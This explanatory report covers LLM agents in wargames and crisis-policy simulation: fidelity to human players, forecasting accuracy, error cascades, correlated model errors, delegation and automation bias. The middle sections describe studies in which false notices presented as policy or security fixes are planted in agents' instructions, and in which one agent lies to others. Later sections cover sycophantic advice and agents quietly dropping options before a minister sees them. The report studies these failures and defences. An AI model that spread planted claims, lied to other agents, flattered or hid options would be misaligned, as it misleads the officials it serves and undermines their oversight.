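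GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions. An action counted as a match if the difference between how often the simulated teams and the expert teams chose it was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models matched on fewer. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, an action that half the human teams chose could be roughly 18 percentage points more or less common in the simulation and still count as a match.

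Some differences between the models and the experts were systematic. All three models were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. A cautious start also restrained the simulated teams less than the human teams. Human teams chose aggressive actions 65% of the time after a de-escalatory first move and 94% of the time after an aggressive one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 100%.

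Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in their simulated discussions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to a team's choices. Hogan and Brennen's games, by contrast, went very differently with hawks than with doves. The results may differ because Lamparth and colleagues had one model write the whole team's conversation instead of giving each player a separate agent.

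*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared newer models with graduate students at American universities, using four exercises the students had played. The exercises covered the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one government, company or other organisation, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The students heard and discussed the results before choosing again, except in the wildfire exercise, which had only one round.

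The researchers gave six models the same briefings and menus. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students, out of 63 choices in the first round and 45 in the second.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

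Random picks from three to six options would agree with the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four models scored above that range in the first round, but in the second every model was within it or just below it.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops, but the study's design could also explain the result. The students knew the results of round one when they made their second set of choices, whereas under the published prompt, a model gives its choices for both rounds in a single reply. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, the models chose their second moves without knowing the results of the first. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, was also not included after round one, which would lower average agreement even if nothing else changed.

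There is also no figure for how often two groups of students would agree. If they agreed on half their choices, Gemini's 54% in round one would be about the best a model could do. A second class playing the same roles would supply that figure. Giving the models the first-round results would make the second round a fair test.

The students and all six models chose more severe actions in round two. Solopova and colleagues judged the reasoning in the models' explanations "normative-cooperative", with little adversarial thinking. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their own categories, because they class strategic stability and economic interest as strategic, and those two together made up at least half of the main arguments. They report no comparable analysis of the students' reasons.

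Even if agents matched human players perfectly, the players might not act like the leaders they represent. Kevin Mather of Johns Hopkins APL told SIGNAL Media that how well models replicate an adversary is a "much harder question" than how well they replicate "us as human players". CSIS recommends agents partly because it is hard to recruit Chinese citizens and Russians with government connections for a game in Washington. That difficulty also leaves few such people to check the agents against.

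Others doubt that matching human choices would be enough. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that people run professional games more to study how players decide than what they decide. Human players hold grudges, forget things and know far less than a language model does, all of which affects how they play. An article in War on the Rocks replies that human players are idiosyncratic too, so the standard for AI should be human play, not perfection. A simple test of that standard is whether a simulated team differs from a human team no more than one human team differs from another. Neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Solopova and colleagues report that comparison.

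### Real outcomes

Le and colleagues went furthest in testing predictions. In September 2026 they published PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. A model reads about a policy as it stood before the decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm them.

Only the first of these, whether a bill passes, has an official answer. The test covered 99 bills, of which 38 passed. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a model predicts correctly. Random guessing would score 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, because Congress passes very few AI bills. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80.

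Adding a list of earlier events raised the score to 0.89, but many events in the collection came from analyses published after the bill's date, so hindsight may have inflated the score. A group of eight agents scored 0.96, but their models were trained after 64% of the bills, so the training data may have included the results.

For benefit and harm, the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. Precision (P) is the share of a model's "benefit" predictions that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the actual benefits that it finds. They combine as:

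F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for benefit and harm, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer. In the main test, that answer was correct in 64% of cases. A model that always gave it would be right 64% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.78 for that answer and 0 for the other, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.39.

That test covered 153 policies and 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers. Le and colleagues either asked about all the stakeholders in one joint prompt or gave each stakeholder its own agent. They also let the separate agents read each other's answers and revise once.

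| Model | One joint prompt | Separate agents | Separate agents after revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The joint prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than the separate agents, and revising changed the scores by at most 0.02. Le and colleagues attribute the gap to a model judging better when it sees all the stakeholders together. But the joint prompt also asks for a neutral analyst's view, while each separate agent must play a stakeholder and reason only from its own interests. Because the reference answers come from experts' published analyses, the role-play itself may have lowered the separate agents' scores. Asking a neutral analyst about one stakeholder at a time would distinguish between the two explanations.

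Longer discussion did not help either. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, targeted messages between agents lowered Qwen's macro-F1 by 0.09. Debate left it unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4% of their answers. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events, however, forecasting agents were slightly more accurate when several ran together. They seemed to have this advantage before they had exchanged anything, perhaps because the prompt told them they were competing.

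Detailed personas, which described what each stakeholder does, wants and fears, improved GPT-3.5's predictions but cut the score of DeepSeek's separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding 16 examples of how earlier policies had affected people raised that score to 0.72. The ministry might therefore get better predictions by giving its agents records of past power cuts than by describing the hospital director in more detail.

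For anyone running simulated negotiations, the most useful experiment is a replay by Le and colleagues. They took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another's proposal, restarted the agent from the same state, and changed one part of the prompt. The agent took the proposed action 5.8% of the time with no proposal, 35.5% with the full proposal, and 40.5% when the prompt only named the action as an available option, without arguing for it.

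The arguments added no detectable effect. The gap between the last two figures could easily be chance, so it does not show that arguments backfire. Suppose the simulated factories agree to cut demand after an eloquent appeal from the grid operator. The ministry might conclude that the appeal persuaded them, when a bare mention of the possibility would have worked as well. The ministry could check by rerunning that turn without the appeal. All 121 cases came from proposals that agents had already accepted, and every recipient ran on DeepSeek, so other agents may respond differently.

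PolicyCast's scores are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and the other two main models from 2024. Testing newer models would create a different problem, because their training data is more likely to include the outcomes. Even GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, gave answers containing the right terms to four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards. The cleanest test would run current models on bills that are still pending and later compare their predictions with the outcomes.

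The reference answers for the 34 stakeholder groups are also less solid than an official record, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted them from the expert analyses and no person coded them. Two people labeled 90 cases from another part of the collection. They agreed on 72% of these cases, and on 95% of the ones both had marked as either benefit or harm. A high score in the main test therefore means agreement with one model's reading of what experts thought would happen.

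Votes provide a firmer record for checking simulations. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a simulation called FlockVote that reproduced the outcome of the 2024 US election, although its results were unstable across three models. One correct result in a two-way race is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time.

### Why foreign policy resists testing

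For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026 for public tests of AI in foreign policy, and found 12. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. Only five dealt with real-world statecraft, including the experiments by Lamparth and colleagues and by Rivera and colleagues.

The true number is probably higher than 12, because Pozniak and Sania screened only titles and abstracts, governments may have secret tests, and the list leaves out Shrivastava and colleagues' work on inconsistency. Mistakes in this field can start wars, so even several times as many would be very few.

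They attribute the shortage partly to the nature of foreign policy. Governments can propose almost anything, including abolishing the institution that enforces the rules, whereas a board game has a fixed list of legal moves. Governments also hide their goals and misstate their intentions, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. If the neighbouring state keeps exporting power after the ministry offers it a concession, nobody will know whether it would have done so without it.

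Success is also hard to define. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own re-election, and how to weigh these goals is a political choice. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing systems on narrow tasks, such as citing evidence correctly or flagging an ambiguous clause, and having an accountable official make the decisions.

These difficulties mostly affect tests of whether simulations predict real outcomes. They are a much weaker reason for not repeating the simulations, which takes only more computing time, or not comparing the results with how people behave, which requires volunteers.

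### Testing whether a simulation widens the options

A simulation can be useful without predicting anything. If the owner of the aluminium smelter phones the prime minister in one run out of a hundred, the ministry may realise that it has no policy on exemptions. Mather's team at Johns Hopkins APL wants decision-makers to gain insights by running simulations many times on their own computers.

The separate claim that a simulation widens the options could be false. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), language models tend to give the most probable responses, so a hundred runs might repeat the same few ideas. PolicyCast gives another reason for doubt. If one prompt can predict better than a group of agents, asking one model for a list of options might work as well as running the whole simulation.

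In a US Air Force trial reported by Breaking Defense (2026), AI tools and human planners proposed responses to problems such as a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tools' proposals were viable. At least one tool also made fewer errors than the planners. These figures don't show whether the tools found anything the planners would have missed.

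Pozniak and Sania suggest judging a set of options by whether it covers the trade-offs, is legally feasible, includes alternatives that do not escalate, and addresses critics' objections. The ministry could also test for novelty by giving several teams of emergency planners the same blackout scenario and the same amount of time. Some teams would work alone, some would read the simulation's runs, and some would get a list of ideas generated from a single prompt. Each team would submit its ten best options. Experts who did not know which team wrote each option would then mark the feasible ones that no team working alone had listed.

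The limit of ten matters because a long enough list will contain almost everything. The ministry could also keep the lists until after the next hard winter and check whether they included the problems it had not expected.

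## How one agent's error spreads to the others

Agents in a simulation read each other's output, so one agent's false statement can end up in every agent's work. An **error cascade** happens when other agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it.

Suppose that in the third round of the blackout game the hospitals' agent reports 240 beds with emergency power, 40 of them free. Another agent, which summarizes each round's messages for the others, writes "240 beds available". The planner reads only the summary and moves 180 care-home residents into the hospitals. The adjudicator accepts the transfer and records in the game state that 60 beds remain. The grid operator sees that the care homes are empty and cuts the power to their district. By now the hospitals' agent also uses the figure of 60 free beds, because its shortened memory no longer includes its original report. The minister reads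 in the final brief that the planner, the grid operator and the hospitals agree there is enough capacity.

In a real blackout, the mistake would become clear when the 41st patient arrived. But the simulation's adjudicator treats the wrong figure as true, so no ambulance is ever turned away and every later round seems to confirm the error.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three causes of such cascades, and all three are present here. Agents treat what other agents tell them as a premise, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and the system stores and reuses unverified claims. Giving the planner the hospitals' original report might not have helped. In experiments reported in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a wrong message from the previous agent could displace a correct answer even when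 the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct the message. The receiving agent tended to adopt the sender's specific mistake.

### Chains, checks and votes

Suppose ten steps lie between the hospitals' report and the minister's brief, each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error, and nothing catches errors. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a check after each step catches 80% of errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and a ten-step chain fails in 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of runs, or about 10%. If the check catches only 20% of errors, perhaps because the checker misreads reports in the same way as the writer, the chain still fails in about a third of runs.

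Voting looks far better on paper. If five agents each have a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of each other, a majority is wrong only when three or more err at once:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If all five share the same mistake, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and four of the agents have added nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the three agents in the minister's brief. If they had counted the beds separately, the brief would look the same, but the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in 8,000. Because all three figures come from one summary, the chance is 1 in 20, the same as the chance that the summary was wrong.

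### Agents that share a model

Agents can also make the same mistake without reading each other's messages. **Model monoculture** means that many agents or institutions rely on the same model and so share its mistakes. If a model misreads "240 beds, 40 free", five copies of it will probably all make the same mistake. If the ministry, the grid operator and the regional health authorities have all bought that model, they may all misread the figures on the same night. When they call each other to check, their matching readings will seem to confirm the error.

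Buying from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

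Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their unanimous answers were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these "errors" are defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree.

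Legal questions have firmer answers, but models still tend to make the same mistakes on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. Still, if a ministry has several models vote on a point of law, the majority can easily outvote the one that is right.

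*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found even higher correlation among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On stock-market calls, the three together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, so the second and third opinions added almost nothing. The paper also gives a formula for the accuracy of voters with correlated errors. If it holds for the five agents above, and their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's models, a majority of them would be wrong about 3.5% of the time. That is much closer to the 5% for identical agents than to the 0.12% for independent ones.

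### What the figure of 17.2 counts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four ways of organising several, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to the abstract of its first version, from December 2025, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, a widely quoted figure, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. That version covered 180 combinations of model, design and task, and a later one covers 260.

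A single agent failed 53% of the time, so a group of independent agents that failed at every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The number therefore can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, though many readers will take it that way, and the first version defined it as the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

The later version separates two measures. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the agents' logs. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. The failure ratios in the table come from the pooled success rates and are slightly lower than the paper's range.

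| Design | How the agents work | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately, with their answers combined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | In debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
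| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret, especially for the independent design. Agents in that design exchange no messages, so errors cannot pass between them, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for it. The factor also did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other features of the systems.

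In the same study, the three designs in which agents communicate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while the independent design made 4.6% more. So communication can remove errors as well as spread them, at least when agents use it to check each other. But the centralised design needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent to reach about the same success rate.

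The averages also cover tasks with very different results. A coordinator with several agents beat a single agent by 81% on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. On a crafting task in the game Minecraft, where each action changes the materials left for the next, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A blackout is more like the crafting task, because the beds and diesel left at noon depend on what everyone did in the morning.

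### A planted error

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly studied how a single error spreads. They built a team of three or four agents in each of six popular multi-agent software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the instructions of one agent, normally the first to act. They then counted the agents that repeated or relied on the notice, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

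Every agent adopted the error in five of the six frameworks, and 89.2% did in the sixth. Including a reviewer or quality-assurance agent did not help, because it adopted the error too.

These figures are close to the worst case. Models learn in training to follow their instructions, so an agent has little reason to doubt a notice in them. When Xie and colleagues instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final product in almost no runs in most settings, but in 47% of runs in one. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth.

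This is a problem for a ministry, because almost everything its agents read will carry some official label. A wrong bed count from an anonymous message might not spread, but the same count under the heading "confirmed by the regional health authority" is much more likely to.

How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it. Two of the frameworks use a hub, an agent that hands out the work and collects the results. In both, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In the blackout game, the summariser and the adjudicator are the hubs, so an official with time to check only two agents should check those.

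Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Each message that contains the error has some probability β of convincing the agent that reads it. If an agent reads n such messages in a round, the chance that it adopts the error is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

For attacks on one framework, AutoGen, the chance that a single message convinces an agent (β) was estimated at about 0.36. Three messages would convince it 74% of the time, even if all three came from the same original mistake, because the formula treats each message as an independent attempt and has no term for where the claim came from.

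The paper also derives a test, which predicts that an error will grow if β × ρ is larger than δ, the rate at which agents recover from the error. The number ρ depends on who reads whom. It is 4 when five agents all read each other, 2 when four agents communicate only through a hub, and 0 when messages run in one direction down a chain. The test would therefore rate every one-way chain as safe. Yet two of the six frameworks were one-way chains, and the error reached all the agents in one and 89.2% in the other. The test predicts whether an error will keep growing round after round, but an error can reach the end of a short chain in a single pass. The path from the hospitals' report to the minister's brief is mostly a short one-way chain.

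Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at the second step, the agents had produced one round of contaminated work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. But these figures measure only how much contaminated work had accumulated before the correction, not whether agents resist a late correction more than an early one.

One tested defence is software that sits between the agents, splits every message into single claims, and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns any that contradict the record to the sender, along with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it either looks up the remaining claims in a reference source or passes them on labelled as unverified.

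| Defence | Runs in which the final product was free of the error | Runs that were also usable | Average time per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 92 seconds |
| Claim checking, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 150 seconds |
| Claim checking, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 218 seconds |

Xie and colleagues adapted two existing safeguards for comparison. These kept the error out of more than three-quarters of final products, but largely by disrupting the work, and they produced a usable result in only 11% and 16% of runs. When the software flagged false claims but could no longer block them, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence.

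### When each agent holds part of the facts

In an emergency, no one knows everything that is happening. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a similar position, using 120 short stories in which people move an object from place to place. Five agents each witness part of a story. Together they have seen enough to work out where the object ended up, but none of them can do it alone. They exchange testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote. Each group consisted of five copies of the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

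When every agent was honest, a majority identified the right location in 72.5% of runs. When an agent that had seen the final move lied about it, the share fell to 14.2%. Yan and colleagues left that agent's vote out of both figures, so the liar's own vote does not explain the drop. About half of the failures ended with a majority for the false location, and the other half ended with no agreement. Grok-4.5 did best of the models when every agent was honest but worst when one lied, so a team's record without a liar may be a poor guide to how it handles a false report.

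The other agents adopted the false testimony more readily than true testimony and kept spreading it after the liar left the discussion. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence made a wrong consensus less common but did not help the group find the truth. An outside reviewer in the blackout game might likewise stop the brief from claiming 240 free beds but be unable to supply the correct figure.

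A deliberate lie is a harder test than an honest mistake. The liar knew the truth, argued against it for three rounds, and deprived the group of a key witness. A summariser that misread a report would not defend its mistake as persistently. But after the liar had gone, the agents that maintained the error were all honest, as the agents in the blackout game would be.

### Predicting where an error will do damage

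In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used measurements of each agent to try to predict how much damage an error would cause. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and had another AI model score how much each agent's input and output had changed. From many such pairs, they estimated how much of a distortion in its input each agent passes on. They then combined these estimates along the routes that messages take between agents.

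In a simplified version with one kind of error, if a summariser passes on 0.9 of a distortion and a planner passes on 0.8 of what it receives, the next agent would receive 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the original distortion. If the error also reaches that agent by a second route that passes on 0.2, the total is 0.92.

The method was good at ranking set-ups from least to most vulnerable. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a model that ignored the steps in between. The method was hardly better than that model at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 instead of 0.25 to 0.26. The ministry could use such a method to decide which of two designs is safer, but not to estimate how often the safer one will mislead the minister.

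It could also help find the faulty agent. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function at a time and used the method to choose a single agent to repair. The repair raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method, which uses the logs to estimate how likely each agent is to be wrong. For agents that work one after another, tracking the risk through several steps improved the estimates only slightly.

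The most useful result for a crisis simulation is that an error in the input all agents share lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only 2 to 4 points for the same kind of error in one agent's input.

Two differences help explain the apparent contradiction with Xie and colleagues, whose single planted error reached nearly every agent. The two teams counted different things, since an agent can repeat a false claim and still answer the question correctly. Yu and colleagues' other agents also still had an uncontaminated copy of the input, whereas Xie and colleagues planted their error at the point on which the rest of the team depended. In the blackout game, the summary and the state that the adjudicator writes would both be shared inputs, so a wrong bed count in either would be the kind of error behind the 16 to 27 points.

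### From test questions to policy

None of these experiments involved policy work. Xie and colleagues used data analysis, competition mathematics and school science questions. Yu and colleagues used questions that require combining facts from several documents, and tested only models from the Qwen family. Kim and colleagues used web research, financial analysis, office tasks and Minecraft, and later added programming. Yan and colleagues used stories that divide up information as a crisis does, but the stories are about where an object is.

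All these tasks have a right answer, which let the researchers tell when an agent had adopted an error. The bed count also has a right answer, so the results should apply to it reasonably well. They apply less well to a claim such as "the factories will comply by evening". Nobody knows whether that is true, so nobody can plant a falsehood about it and count who believes it. The claim-checking defence would have no reference source for the claim and would have to pass it on as unverified. Most of the important claims in a policy brief might end up labelled that way.

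Programming is a particularly weak guide to policy work. A program with a wrong number often crashes or fails a test, which gives the agents a reason to look for the mistake, while a brief with a wrong number reads as smoothly as a correct one. However, policy work has readers who know the field, like the Latvian attaché who noticed the invented safety zone in the Arctic game. A hospital manager would probably notice the 240 free beds in January, but only if someone showed them the brief.

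The percentages will also change with the models, the prompts and the number of agents, so the ministry would learn more from testing its own system. It could plant the wrong bed count in the shared summary in 20 runs and in the planner's private notes in another 20, and compare both with 20 clean runs. In each run it would record which agents repeat the figure, whether any agent checks the hospitals' report, and whether the advice to the minister changes. It would also need to record where each agent got the figure, so that three agents that read the same summary count as one source.

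## How advice from agents turns into a decision

A wrong bed count in a brief harms nobody until someone acts on it, and the minister in the blackout example can still put the brief aside and telephone a hospital. **Delegation** means giving an agent the power to decide or make commitments, either in law or in practice. Delegation in practice tends to grow step by step, and a ministry can hand its agents more and more of a decision without announcing it, while the minister still signs every order.

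| Step | What the agents do | What the minister still does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the options | Cut twelve possible responses to three | Picks one of the three or asks for others |
| Rank them | Put disconnecting the eastern district first | Decides whether to trust the ranking |
| Draft the text | Write the order and the public statement | Edits or signs |
| Set the default | Pre-select that order on the approval form | Signs, or takes the trouble to change the selection |
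| Act unless stopped | Disconnect the district at 18:00 if nobody objects | Can object before 18:00 |
| Act alone | Disconnect the district and report it afterwards | Reads the report |

Suppose one of the twelve responses was to shut down the aluminium smelter, which would have saved as much power as the eastern district uses. In the simulated runs, the smelter's owner kept telephoning the prime minister, so the agents scored the shutdown as politically damaging and dropped it. At ten to six the minister sees three options, all of which cut off homes, and signs the order that has already been prepared. The decision is legally the minister's, but the agents had already chosen the smelter over people's homes, and the minister never knew there was a choice. If the ministry then presents the order as the minister's considered choice, that is a form of decision laundering. Presenting a human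 choice as a finding of the simulation is another.

An official can bias the advice without meaning to, just by how they write the prompt. Guidance sometimes tells officials to give a chatbot context, such as which minister they are briefing. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch found that changing details such as the minister's name sometimes reversed the position that the chatbot presented as following the best available evidence. A minister could therefore receive advice that repeats their own known views but is presented as evidence-based.

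Limiting agents to a supporting role does not remove the problem either. In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, Caballero and Jenkins (2024) conclude that language models are better suited to supporting strategic decisions than to leading them, but warn that an invented detail even in a summary could be catastrophic if senior commanders rely on it during a war.

The steps measure how much of a decision the agents have taken over, not how much harm they can do. An agent that renews parking permits on its own has reached the last step, but agents that choose which options a minister sees during a blackout have far more power.

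### How readily people follow a machine

The early steps matter more if people tend to accept what a machine recommends. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject such advice despite evidence that it is good.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, run before governments made much use of language models. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, that was right or wrong at random. Most participants could then change their answers. After the algorithm's advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching,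 compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers attribute this to a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. Half of the advice was right, however, so switching was not always a mistake.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. Across all trials in the easier rounds, whether the algorithm's advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed it to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

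The cadets also took more notice of how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, but West Point's training may not be the reason for the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, although the main comparison adjusts for that.

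Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures are probably much too high. Only about half of the trials came with correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. Yet they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, so correct advice must usually have matched their first answers. The paper says the test covered only advice that contradicted the first answer, but it included 516 cadet trials, about as many as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The test therefore seems to have counted people as rejecting correct advice when they kept an answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

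People sometimes ignore good advice, and the results can be terrible. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. People can also rely on bad advice, and setting a default can lead them to do so. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

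The wider evidence suggests that people are less prone to automation bias when they have expertise and a stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no reason to care about the answer, while all four of the others used experts doing tasks from their own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

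More reliable software may make the problem worse. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An official who has seen the ministry's agents get forty briefs right is poorly prepared to catch an error in the next one.

### Advice from language models

People can trust a language model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. The chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons than the human advisers, and participants rated them as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. This result may not apply to an official choosing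 between unfamiliar ways of rationing power, who may have less firm views on the choice than people have about charity.

Advice did change decisions in a large field experiment, even though the people deciding had not asked for it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a public hospital in China randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, over a month and more than 10,000 visits. The doctors' decisions shifted in the direction of the chatbot's advice to the patients. The chatbot was especially clear about diagnostic tests, giving an unambiguous recommendation 94.5% of the time, and the paper connects this pattern to developers' worries about legal liability. Chatbots could influence a ministry in the same way even if it buys no agents. If hospitals, factories and mayors consult chatbots before they call the minister, the developers' caution may affect what the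 minister decides.

A chatbot can also reinforce what someone already wants to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of choice, and finds that the framing of the model's advice disproportionately favoured people's first inclination. A minister who leans towards cutting off the eastern district might receive a well-written case for doing so.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how much of their own judgement people keep when they receive a number. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw recommendations and forecast again. With two AI recommendations in front of them, they kept about a third of the weight on their first estimate. Suppose an official expects a measure to save 300 megawatts and two AI tools both put the figure at 600. The official's final estimate would be about

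⅓ × 300 + ⅔ × 600 = 500 megawatts

The same experiment included a workplace AI that shifted its number to cancel out an error in the participant's personal AI. If the right answer was 500 and the personal AI gave 600, the workplace AI would give 400. This reduced the average error but did not remove it. An official could therefore end up closer to the right answer by reading a figure that the AI's designers knew was wrong.

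None of the four experiments involved a minister or a crisis team. The ministry could run its own test by giving several groups of officials the same blackout brief, except that the smelter option is listed first, last or not at all. If few officials in the group without the option ask whether anyone considered the smelter, that would suggest that whoever chooses the options has a lot of power over the decision.

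### When an agent should decide

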